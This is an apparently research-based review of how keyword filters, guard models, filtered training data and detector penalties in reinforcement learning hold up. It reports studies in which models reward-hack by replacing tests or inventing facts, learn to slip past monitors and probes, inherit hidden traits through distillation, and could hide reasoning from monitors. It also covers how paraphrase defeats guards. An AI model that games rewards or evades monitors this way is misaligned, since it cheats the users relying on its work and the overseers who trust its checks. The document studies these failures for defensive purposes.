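Like the Chinese chatbots' filters, the guards treated translations differently. This was a sign of keyword matching in the chatbots, but it is weaker evidence of it in the guards, which mostly still worked when the English wording changed. A simpler explanation is that small guards understand some languages badly. They may also react to a mismatch in language, since the agent's own notes often repeated the translated request in English.

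The strongest guard, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave the same verdicts when the researchers reworded, translated or removed the request. On these tasks, it could evidently decide from the agent's actions and what the agent had read, so its stability is little evidence of how it would handle rewording when the verdict depended on the request.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models respond to harm itself. In a small model, harmful content affected refusal more than alarming words did. The model refused 100% of harmful prompts, with or without such words, 59% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, and 8% of plain harmless ones.

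### Why the tests disagree

Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded a request that was only background to the action under review, whereas Zhang and colleagues changed the text that the model had to accept or refuse. Zhang and colleagues also chose the word most likely to matter, and their synonym test used only prompts that the model already refused.

How robust a guard appears can depend heavily on which prompts a researcher tests and which words they replace. Suppose a guard judges 1,000 requests, and a single word decides its verdict in 50 of them. An ordinary paraphrase replaces that word in 20 of the 50, so the guard changes 2% of its verdicts and looks robust. A researcher who tests only those 50 requests and replaces the deciding word each time will see every verdict change.

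The first figure better reflects what most users will experience, and the second what a determined attacker could achieve. Training a guard model to classify paraphrases the same way can improve both. But ordinary paraphrases often keep the word that decides the verdict, while an attacker who can see the verdicts will keep rewording until that word is gone.

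## What a model still learns when training text is filtered by word

A developer can try to keep a language model from learning something by removing it from the training text. The simplest way is to drop every document that contains certain words. If this works, it is a stronger safeguard than a guard model or a trained refusal, because a model that never learned an answer can't give it to a user who rewords the question. But the unwanted content may appear in documents without the listed words, and a model may work some of it out from the text that remains.

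### A keyword list that worked

The best evidence for this kind of filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights each from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological weapons removed. They tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public test about viruses and laboratory methods. Its questions are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous subjects.

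They had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 scientific papers on these subjects and check that each was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The final list had 6,178 terms, including "inactivated vaccine", "coronaviruses" and even "bioinformatics". The filter removed any document that contained at least two of them.

Training had two phases. The first used 500 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, and the second used 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and worked questions. The list alone removed 8.42% of the documents in the first phase, or about 35 million, and 9.36% in the second. In another version, a classifier checked the second-phase documents the list had caught and restored those it classified as harmless, which lowered the share removed in that phase to 4.96%.

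Even with a classifier in both phases, filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, no choices shown | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List in both phases | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List, with a classifier in phase two | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier in both phases | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

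The filtered models did no better than guessing, which would score 25% on either biology test, when they couldn't see the answer choices. They stayed well above 25% on multiple choice, perhaps because the choices contained clues. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP-Bio. O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the choices alone, but some clues may have remained.

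The filters did little harm to general performance. Filtering with the list alone lowered the score by about half a point, and the versions with a classifier scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model, mostly because of one reading test.

#### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so the researchers tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them on papers about the unwanted subjects. The fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps, each one an adjustment of the weights, and used 305 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models remained resistant for the whole run and did better than the rival safeguards in nearly every comparison.

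One alternative to filtering is circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores.

Still, 10,000 steps took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can easily run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get. The WMDP tests and their accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to produce.

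The filter offered no protection when the information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and both the filtered and unfiltered models answered well when given the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what it never learned, although a person with the same tool could read the page without the model's help. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and a helpful abstract together.

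### Why a leaky list was enough

In labelled tests, the list caught about 98% of the unwanted documents, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were unwanted, depending on the test set. That share was probably lower on ordinary web pages, few of which are about dangerous biology. The researchers had set their classifier to remove any document with more than about a 1% probability of being unwanted. When they raised this threshold to 50%, the list and classifier together removed 0.94% of the web documents, about a ninth of what the list removed alone.

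A list can catch nearly all the documents on a subject even if it omits many of the subject's terms. Suppose a virology paper uses ten technical terms, and each has an even chance of being on the list. The paper gets through only if the list contains none of the ten or exactly one:

(1 + 10) / 2^10 = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 1%

The list is missing half the vocabulary and still catches 99% of such papers. (The calculation assumes that the chances are independent. In practice a list is likely to miss several terms from the same neglected topic.)

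A spammer could defeat this filter in minutes by replacing all but one of the terms. Virologists have no reason to do this. They use standard terms so that colleagues can find and understand their work.

#### Facts and habits

Filtering seems to affect what a model knows more than how it behaves. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two smaller models from earlier work by Maini and colleagues, one of them trained on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better than the other, and it was considerably more likely to follow examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

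Their explanation, which they call a guess, is that a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, so a filter can remove most of them. A model can learn rudeness, or a willingness to do whatever a user asks, from almost any text because neither depends on a particular fact. The two models had only 1.7 billion weights each. If the explanation is right, word lists are better suited to filtering out virology than rudeness.

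### Working out a fact from scattered hints

A filter can remove every statement of a fact and leave documents that hint at it. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tests whether a model can combine such hints. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance and direction between known cities and a place called "City 50337". One statement gave its distance to Sydney as 16,900 km.

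The distance from Sydney to an unnamed city places that city somewhere on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from a second known city gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and a third distance usually settles which point is right. The unnamed city was Paris, and a filter that removed every document containing the word "Paris" would have left all of these distances in the training text.

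The training data covered five hidden cities, with 5,045 examples for each. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model couldn't simply learn that the hidden city was near Brussels. The researchers added small errors to the distances so they wouldn't match figures the model had already memorised.

The model then had to say which country City 50337 was in, what its real name was and what people ate there. It had seen no such questions during fine-tuning and wasn't allowed to reason in writing before answering. It consistently gave the right answers for City 50337 more often than it gave those same answers when asked about a different hidden place, which served as the baseline.

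Models also learned from single coin flips whether a coin was biased, and from pairs of numbers which formula connected them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task the researchers gave to both. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of training it on them. This suggests that the trained model had worked out the answers during training, not when someone asked.

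The ability was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the formulas. The hints were also unusually easy to learn from. The model was trained on thousands of them in a row, in much the same format and always with the same name for the hidden city. Hints about a censored fact in web text would be scattered among hundreds of millions of documents on other subjects.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are a more realistic test, though nobody designed them as one. Their training text still contained plenty of general biology, but they did no better than guessing when the prompt left out the answer choices, so they evidently didn't reconstruct much of what the list had removed. However, these were small models with little training, and GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 suggests that stronger models would infer more from the same hints.

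### Traits that pass from teacher to student

Developers also train models on the output of other models. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, often so that a small, cheap model can do some of a large one's work. The student may train on text the teacher wrote or on the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. The probabilities carry more information because they also cover the tokens the teacher didn't choose.

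A student model can still pick up a teacher model's unwanted trait after every mention of that trait has been removed from the teacher's training material for the student. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. As Madl (2026) summarises their result in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, a student can pick up a teacher's preference, persona or harmful tendencies from number sequences that never refer to the trait, provided the two models started from the same weights.

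An experiment with small image networks helps explain this. Each network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and a few spare outputs. A teacher network learns to recognise handwritten digits, but its spare outputs are left untrained. A student network with the same starting weights then learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student can recognise digits afterwards, even though it never trained on them. In one of Madl's versions of the experiment, it got 82.5% right.

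This works because all the outputs depend on the same inner weights. Learning the digits changed the teacher's inner weights, which also changed its spare outputs. To match those outputs, the student had to adjust its own inner weights. Because it started with the same weights as the teacher, this moved them partly in the direction the teacher's had moved. A student with different starting weights did no better than chance.

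#### Why neighbouring words carry the signal

Madl found that a preference for a single word can also pass between language models by another route, which doesn't require the models to share starting weights. The teacher was a model fine-tuned to favour one word, such as "seven". The student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities after random strings of tokens, but the loss excluded "seven", which Madl calls masking, so the student got no direct training to say "seven" more or less often.

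On neutral prompts, the average probability of the masked word still rose from about 0.007% to 51% in a model called Pythia and reached 62% in a version of Qwen.

The reason is the way a language model turns its internal state into words. The state is a list of numbers, and the model stores another list of the same length, called a row, for each token. It scores a token by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Pythia has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer numbers in each row, which forces many tokens to share directions. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar rows.

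Suppose each row has only three numbers. The teacher's bias toward "seven" has also made "six" and "eight" more likely, and to match the teacher, the student has to raise both scores by 2.

| Token | Row | Change in score if the state moves by (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| six | (2, 1, 0) | +2 |
| eight | (2, −1, 0) | +2 |
| seven (masked) | (2, 0, 1) | +2 |
| garden | (0, 1, −1) | 0 |

To raise both scores by 2, the student has to add 1 to the first number of its state and leave the second unchanged. It does not need to change the third. The score of "seven" then also goes up by 2, although "seven" played no part in training.

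Madl tested this explanation in two ways. The first test masked the hidden word's neighbours too. The probability of the hidden word fell from 49% to 33% with the 5 closest neighbours masked, to 21% with 20, and to 3% with 100. Masking the same number of unrelated but equally common tokens made no difference. The second test removed whatever the hidden word's row shared with its neighbours. In the example, this would turn the row for "seven" into (0, 0, 1), and its score would no longer rise with the others. In the real models the effect almost disappeared, while removing a random part of the same size did nothing.

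A filter might therefore have to mask a hundred other words to keep out one. Similarly, the forum moderator in the earlier example had to block the word "less" to catch paraphrases of "coupon".

#### Masking a real blocklist

Madl also tested a blocklist that developers use, a public list of 403 offensive terms called LDNOOBW. Madl masked all 55 terms that corresponded to a single token. Five of these words, each preferred by a teacher, still became 1,000 to 100,000 times as likely as before.

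Even after these increases, the words may still be rare. A word that starts at one in ten million tokens and becomes a thousand times as likely appears once in ten thousand. Madl also picked the five words because most of their neighbours were not on the list, which included between one and five of each word's 40 closest. An offensive word whose neighbours are nearly all on the list would probably transfer less. The result shows that masking a standard list can fail, but it doesn't give the failure rate for the whole list.

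The findings are also limited because the method hid words from the loss without removing them from a corpus, and in most experiments the student trained on random tokens. When it trained on natural text with the word deleted, the probability rose by 15 percentage points instead of 49. For names made of several tokens, only the first token transferred. The teachers also had a strong, deliberately implanted preference.

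Researchers also disagree about how traits are transmitted in the original number-sequence experiments. Schrodi and colleagues attribute the effect to a small number of key tokens and found that it didn't need similar rows. When Madl repeated the test with number sequences, a masked favourite digit reached a probability of only 1.7%, though this was about 110 times its normal level. Editing the row removed the increase, but Madl accepts that neighbouring words may not be the main way traits are transmitted through number sequences.

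A word preference is easy to spot in the trained student model. Madl compared students with and without a hidden preference, looking for tokens that had become unusually likely. The masked word was among the top five candidates in all 32 cases.

#### Behaviour with no telltale word

Some traits don't depend on particular words. Madl trained a teacher model to agree with any factual claim a user made, true or false, then masked words such as "yes", "no", "right" and "wrong" while a student model learned from it. The student still acquired 63% of the teacher's extra tendency to agree with false claims. Also masking the neighbours of those words reduced this only to 59%, whereas the same step had nearly eliminated the preference for a single word. Masking up to a thousand of the words that best predicted agreement didn't remove the behaviour either.

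The prompts still contained factual claims, so the student was training on relevant situations rather than meaningless numbers. The test also used only about 20 facts. Even so, a word list probably couldn't have prevented the learning.

Rewriting the data doesn't reliably help. In two other 2026 studies that Madl cites, Gisler and colleagues found that traits can pass through faithful paraphrases, and Draganov and colleagues found that planted training data could survive eleven defences, including a complete paraphrase.

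### What word lists remove by mistake

A word list that misses some unwanted content can also remove a lot of harmless text. The best-known case is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a large collection of English web pages for training language models. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge and colleagues, 2021) describes how C4's makers took an April 2019 snapshot of the web and dropped every page containing any word on the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". Judging by its initials, this is the list that Madl masked.

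The audit found that the list disproportionately removed text by and about minority groups. This bias is easy to produce because a word used as an insult or a search term for pornography in one place can be an ordinary description, or a joke between friends, in another. Dodge and colleagues also published a version of C4 without the word filter, so other researchers can check what the filter removed.

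A filter that removes a document for containing a single listed word is more likely to wrongly remove long documents. Suppose one word in 100,000 is an innocent use of a listed word. A 1,000-word article then has about a 1% chance of containing at least one, while a 50,000-word book has a 39% chance. Requiring two different terms, as O'Brien and colleagues did, reduces wrongful removals caused by stray words, but not those of documents on a subject that shares its vocabulary with the unwanted one.

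Their filter removed many pages because they mentioned COVID-19. A random sample of the removed pages included a news report on oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a cancelled college basketball tournament, and a programmer's question about making software harder to copy. The classifier had checked all three and still removed them, because the researchers had set it to remove anything even slightly suspicious.

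Filtering whole websites is even cruder. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) excluded a site from its training corpus if too large a share of the site's pages contained banned expressions. The paper prioritized catching as much harmful text as possible and accepted that the blocklist would include many harmless sites.

These mistakes are easy to overlook. The clinic whose email landed in a spam folder would eventually hear from its patients, but nobody tells a website's owner that a training filter has dropped the site. Standard tests may not reveal the loss either. O'Brien and colleagues removed more than 8% of their documents and saw almost no change in general test scores, yet they warn that the missing text could affect a model in ways such tests don't measure.

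### Absorbing what a filter missed

Unlike spammers, these models had no incentive to get around the filter. In pretraining and distillation, the loss measures only how well a model predicts the data it receives, so two different filters that left the same documents would produce the same model.

Madl's student models became more likely to use the words masked in their training text, so the same list applied to their answers would have caught them more often. When training instead rewards answers that escape the filter, the effect can be the opposite. A model that loses reward for every listed word should use fewer of them, whether it drops the subject or finds other ways to write about it. None of the studies of filtered training text rewarded a model for escaping a detector, so they are no evidence that models learn to do so.

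As with planted documents, a person can exploit what the filter misses. Someone who supplies a teacher model can test which traits get past a developer's word filter and choose one that does. The supplier is the adaptive adversary here, and the student only learns from the text it receives.

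## What a model learns when training penalises what a detector catches

A developer who adds a detector to the reward in reinforcement learning scores each answer like this:

reward = task success − penalty if the detector flags the answer

A model can avoid the penalty by dropping the behaviour or only the signs of it that the detector catches. If the behaviour helps with the task, dropping only the signs scores higher, because the model keeps the points it got by misbehaving. The pill seller faced much the same choice when looking for a best response to a filter, but here the training program selects the option.

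Suppose a model earns 1 point for a program that passes a set of tests and loses 1 point if a detector flags the program as cheating.

| Answer | Task success | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt that fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest attempt that works | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cheating that the detector catches | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheating that the detector misses | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a common training method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose that on a hard problem the model writes five honest failures, two cheats that the detector catches and one that it misses. The missed cheat earns a reward of 1 and the other seven answers earn 0, so the average is 0.125. The missed cheat is 0.875 above the average and the others are 0.125 below it, so training makes that kind of cheating more likely and honest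 attempts less likely.

On an easier problem, the model might write four honest successes, two honest failures, one caught cheat and one missed cheat. The average is now 0.625, and five answers each score 0.375 above it. Training still reinforces the missed cheat, but it reinforces each of the four honest successes just as strongly.

### Random errors and errors a model can learn

Some detector mistakes do much more damage in training than others. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifiers, the programs or models that check answers and set the reward. It separates random errors, which depend only on whether the answer is right, from systematic errors, which also depend on something else about the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error, but not a random one.

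Random errors weaken the reward without changing what it favours. If a verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of right ones, a right answer earns 0.8 points on average and a wrong one earns 0.1. The difference is 0.7 instead of 1:

difference = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of right answers rejected

The model therefore learns more slowly, but it still learns to give right answers. If both error rates are 50%, right and wrong answers are penalised equally on average, so the model can't learn to prefer either. If both rates are higher than 50%, training favours wrong answers.

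Some models tolerate a lot of this noise. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and training still raised a model's score on a maths test from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model's performance collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic verifier errors on arithmetic problems, where they could check every answer exactly. In some runs, the verifier accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly still did the sums properly. When the word was "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy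 levelled off at 64.3% with "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier.

The outcome depended mainly on how often the word appeared in the model's answers at the start and on whether those answers tended to be right. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In another test, the verifier accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the right one. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range by accepting near misses on only one side. The verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but the model ended up less accurate, probably because training pushed its answers toward that side.

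Rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the verifier gave no credit for answers with a common formatting mark, the model stopped using the mark and eventually became about as accurate as one trained with a perfect verifier, because arithmetic doesn't depend on formatting.

In a more extreme version, the verifier rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo3-7B kept writing in English but learned to do so in a way that the detector misclassified. Both models avoided rejection and went on to learn arithmetic.

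### Comparing real monitors with random ones

Wong and colleagues studied the same problem in reward hacking, which means earning a high training reward in a way the designers did not intend. They built three tasks, each with a loophole:

| Task | What earns points | The hack |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Passing tests (3.0) and code that compiles (0.5) | Replacing the tests |
| Medical advice | Agreeing with a doctor's answer (1.0), or with the patient's wrong guess (0.5) | Agreeing with the patient |
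| Short biographies | Accuracy, quality and detail, with detail counting double | Inventing facts |

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, ten times in each setup, with the training data in a different order each time. Most of the detailed tests used the programming task, where all ten runs without a monitor ended in reward hacking.

One real monitor was a probe trained to recognise deception in unrelated text. The other was a judge, a much larger language model that rated each answer for signs of cheating. On answers collected beforehand, the probe was right 76% of the time and the judge 86%. A flagged answer lost 3.0 points, the same amount it gained for passing the tests. Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the trained models solved far fewer problems than models trained without the loophole.

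For comparison, the researchers simulated monitors by taking the correct verdict on every answer and reversing some at random, so the errors had no pattern for the model to learn. Simulated monitors that were 70% or 90% accurate matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy at suppressing hacking and preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

Wong and colleagues explain the result for the 90% monitor by comparing expected rewards. A hack earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it. An honest attempt earns 0.5 for code that compiles and another 3.0 about 35% of the time, but the monitor wrongly penalises 10% of honest attempts.

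- Hacking: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8
- Trying to solve the problem: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

Trying to solve the problem earns more reward than hacking, so training should favour it. But the same calculation for a monitor with 70% accuracy gives 1.4 for hacking and only 0.65 for trying. That monitor's good result therefore partly reflects how badly the real monitors did. With these rewards, trying earns more than hacking only if a random monitor's accuracy is above 1 − s/2, where s is the share of problems the model can solve. If the model can solve 35% of them, the monitor's accuracy must be above 82.5%.

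The calculation changes if the monitor's errors follow a pattern. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of all hacks but always misses one kind. That kind earns 3.5 points every time, and a model that writes about 100,000 answers in a training run has many chances to come across it. As training makes that kind of hack more common, the monitor catches a smaller share of all hacks.

This is roughly what happened to the judge, whose accuracy dropped by 43% during training in the first three runs. Three other judges played no part in the training, but their accuracy on the same runs dropped by 30% to 34%. A developer who used one of them as a second opinion would have gained less than that judge's separate test scores suggested. All four judges may have been too weak or needed better prompts.

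### What reduced reward hacking

Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were about equally accurate as judges on the fixed set, at 85.2% and 85.7%. But models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B. Having the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B and made GLM 5.1 worse.

Larger penalties and more sensitive monitors also reduced hacking. When the penalty was small or rare, the model learned to hack without needing to evade the monitor, because hacking still increased its reward despite the occasional penalty. But too much pressure could stop the model from solving problems. With a doubled penalty that rose with the monitor's suspicion score, 40% of runs ended with a model that instead wrote useless answers that the monitor didn't flag.

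Another option, which Wong and colleagues call screening, is to leave flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them. With probes, this removed the incentive to change the hidden states that the probe read, though some hacking continued. With judges, screening made no difference. Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. It removed every successful hack, but answers that solved the problem and also replaced the tests still earned full points, so training kept reinforcing the habit of replacing tests.

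Easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. When the researchers used problems the model could solve more often, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in hacking, and it began about 70 steps later on average. This is consistent with the break-even formula. If the model can solve 60% of the problems instead of 35%, a random monitor needs to be only 70% accurate for honesty to earn more reward than hacking.

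The researchers then combined easier problems and a more sensitive monitor with either a stronger judge or a screening probe. On the medical task, both combinations reduced hacking to the level of models trained without the loophole. On the biographies, the combination with the judge eliminated an increase of about 86 percentage points, while the one with the probe reduced hacking by only 9. No method fully stopped hacking without lowering performance, and all the results come from one small model that didn't reason in writing before answering.

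One failed run could easily have passed for a success. Early in training, a very sensitive probe wrongly flagged about 60% of the model's answers as hacks. The model never started hacking, and by the end the probe flagged almost nothing. But training had removed the false alarms partly by changing the model's hidden states so much that the probe now caught only 48% of a stored set of real hacks, down from 89%.

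Wong and colleagues' monitors checked only finished answers and hidden states, but developers also monitor the reasoning that some models write before they answer. Earlier research has found that models trained against monitors that read their text can stop showing visible signs of a behaviour but keep the behaviour itself. However, *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) reports that models learn to reason inside innocent-looking text much less easily than they learn to hide a message there, except on one task that made hiding unusually convenient.

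### A penalty on "wait" and "hmm"

Penalising words can work when a model has little to gain from the behaviour behind them. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, trained two versions of its model Mellum 2. The Thinking version writes out its reasoning before it answers, while the Instruct version is supposed to answer briefly. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes an early run in which the Instruct version began to reason at length in its answers, repeatedly second-guessing itself.

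Models tend to mark this kind of reasoning with the same few words, such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm", so the developers reduced the reward for a correct answer according to how many of these words it contained, in three steps of increasing strength. They exempted tasks where the words could legitimately be part of the answer. They compared maths answers from near the end of training with those from a run without the penalty.

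| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection words per answer | 7.3 | 0.6 |
| Reflection words per 1,000 characters | 0.75 | 0.21 |
| Implied length of an answer | about 9,700 characters | about 2,900 characters |

The last row is approximate because it is the first row divided by the second. The number of these words per answer fell by 92%, but much of this was because the answers got shorter. An answer of 2,900 characters would have contained about 2.1 of them at the earlier density. The rest of the drop, from 2.1 to 0.6, came from the model using them less densely.

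The shorter answers are better evidence of a real change than the word count. A model that had only replaced "wait" with an unlisted word would have kept writing long answers. The developers penalised length separately, but only for answers near the maximum. Some reasoning may remain, phrased in words the count doesn't include. Kojic and colleagues don't compare accuracy with and without the word penalty, so it is unclear whether the shorter answers were less accurate.

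They adapted their penalty from a method that does have accuracy figures. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, also counted reflection words, but combined the count with a penalty on the length of every correct answer:

reward = correct × (1 − a × word penalty − b × length penalty)

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and a and b set the weight of each penalty. Replacing a listed word with an unlisted one doesn't shorten an answer, so the length penalty makes this way of avoiding the word penalty less useful. On five maths tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters gave answers that were 53.1% shorter on average, and its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points. For a model with 7 billion parameters, answers were 35.0% shorter and accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

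Yu and colleagues had already found that right answers on a difficult maths competition contained fewer reflection words than wrong ones. This doesn't prove that reflection caused the errors, since harder problems lead to more of both. But it suggests that the models could reflect much less without losing much task reward. In Wong and colleagues' programming task, by contrast, a model that stopped hacking lost the 3.0 points that hacking reliably earned on each problem it couldn't solve.

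### OpenAI's goblins

Reinforcement learning can also spread a habit that nobody intended to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% and of "gremlin" by 52%. A single mention was harmless, but later models mentioned goblins even more often.

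The main clue was a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style. When its staff compared answers to the same problems, they found that the reward tended to be higher for answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

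OpenAI applied the reward only when the model was using the Nerdy personality, but as mentions of goblins and gremlins increased with that personality, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. Developers often reuse a model's answers as training examples, which can spread a habit further, and OpenAI found many such mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. Unlike the hidden preferences in subliminal learning, these words were visible in the text, so a search could find them once someone knew to look.

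OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. Removing the reward took away the cause but didn't undo what existing models had learned or clean up examples they had already written, so there was good reason to filter the data as well. Because OpenAI made both changes, its account doesn't show how much each contributed.

Filtering alone would probably have been a weak fix. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, so a filter for only "goblin" and "gremlin" would have missed them. A filter for every creature would have removed mentions of frogs, most of which were legitimate. If OpenAI had kept the reward and only penalised "goblin", the model could still have earned that reward by mentioning another creature.

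OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause of the goblin mentions. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex, its programming assistant, telling the model to avoid them. This was quick and required no retraining, but it left the habit in the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command that lets users start Codex without the instruction.

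## How to build filters that are harder to get around

Designers probably can't build a filter that nobody can get around, but they can make evasion harder. In the pill example, normalisation undid the easy respelling, so the seller turned to a paraphrase, which took more effort. Most repairs similarly remove one easy change and leave the evader with harder ones. Repairs also burden the defender, and some burden innocent users more.

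### Encoders that tolerate odd spelling

Before a classifier can judge a text, an encoder has to turn the words into numbers. Many encoders look up each word in a fixed vocabulary, so they treat an unfamiliar misspelling as an unknown word. *RETVec* describes Google's alternative, which builds the numbers from a word's characters. Its training includes many misspelled words, so "coupon" and "c0upon" end up with similar numbers. This does much the same job as a normalisation table, but nobody has to list the character substitutions.

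Google (2023) reports that the new encoder raised the detection rate of Gmail's spam classifier by 38%, cut false positives by 19.4% and cut the use of Google's specialised AI processors by 83%. Better filters usually need more computing power, but this encoder has only about 200,000 weights and let Google shrink the model that processes its output.

Google doesn't give the rates before the change, which makes the first two figures hard to interpret. A classifier that already caught 73% of spam couldn't catch 38% more, because that would be over 100%. Gmail as a whole surely did better than 73%, so the 38% figure presumably describes one classifier among several, or only the mail that is harder to classify.

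The encoder makes respelling much less useful to a spammer, but it doesn't help against rewording, such as "Quote my name and pay a fifth less", which has no odd spelling to correct.

### Training a guard to treat paraphrases alike

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured how often guard models change their verdicts when an answer is reworded, and trained six guards to change them less often. Each guard gives an answer a safety score between 0 and 1, and 0.5 or more counts as safe. One guard scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98 but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" at 0.41.

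A small language model reworded a large number of answers, then judged which rewordings had kept the meaning. The label flip rate is the share of answers for which at least one rewording changed the guard's verdict. For the larger version of Llama Guard 3, the rate was 50% among answers confidently rated unsafe (scores of 0.25 or below), 83% among doubtful answers, and 0.25% among answers confidently rated safe (scores of 0.75 or above). The 50% matters most to an evader because the guard would have blocked those answers in their original wording.

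Pinneri and Louizos trained a guard by choosing one target score for each set of paraphrases and moving every score in the set toward it. This needs no human labels, but the choice of target matters a lot. Suppose five versions of an answer score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95. Their mean is 0.50, which just counts as safe, even though three of the five scored far lower.

The method therefore converts the scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and checks whether they lean to one side:

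skew = (Q1 + Q3 − 2 × median) / (Q3 − Q1)

Q1 and Q3 are the 25th and 75th percentiles. In the example, the skew is about 0.8, so a few high scores are pulling the average up and the target is the 25th percentile, 0.25. If a few low scores were pulling the average down, the target would be the 75th percentile. With neither, it would be about the 40th, which is slightly cautious.

Guards trained on the mean flipped even less often, but largely because they learned to label almost everything safe, and they became less accurate on a separate test. Five of the six guards trained on the cautious target avoided this drop in accuracy, and the sixth lost only about 0.1 points.

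| Guard (billions of weights) | Average flip rate before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8) | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1) | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian (8) | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian (2) | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma (9) | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma (2) | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

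The flip rate fell by about 58% on average. But the ShieldGemma guards still got fewer than half of the test answers right after training, so a guard can be consistent and still wrong.

The gains in accuracy are better evidence than the flip rates that training changed how the guards judge text. Each flip rate is an unweighted average of the rates for the three groups, so it doesn't measure how often a typical answer flips. The rate within a group can also change without any verdict changing. Pinneri and Louizos found that rescaling ShieldGemma's scores, which can't move any of them across 0.5, cut its flip rate for doubtful answers from 50% to 3% because different answers now fell into that group.

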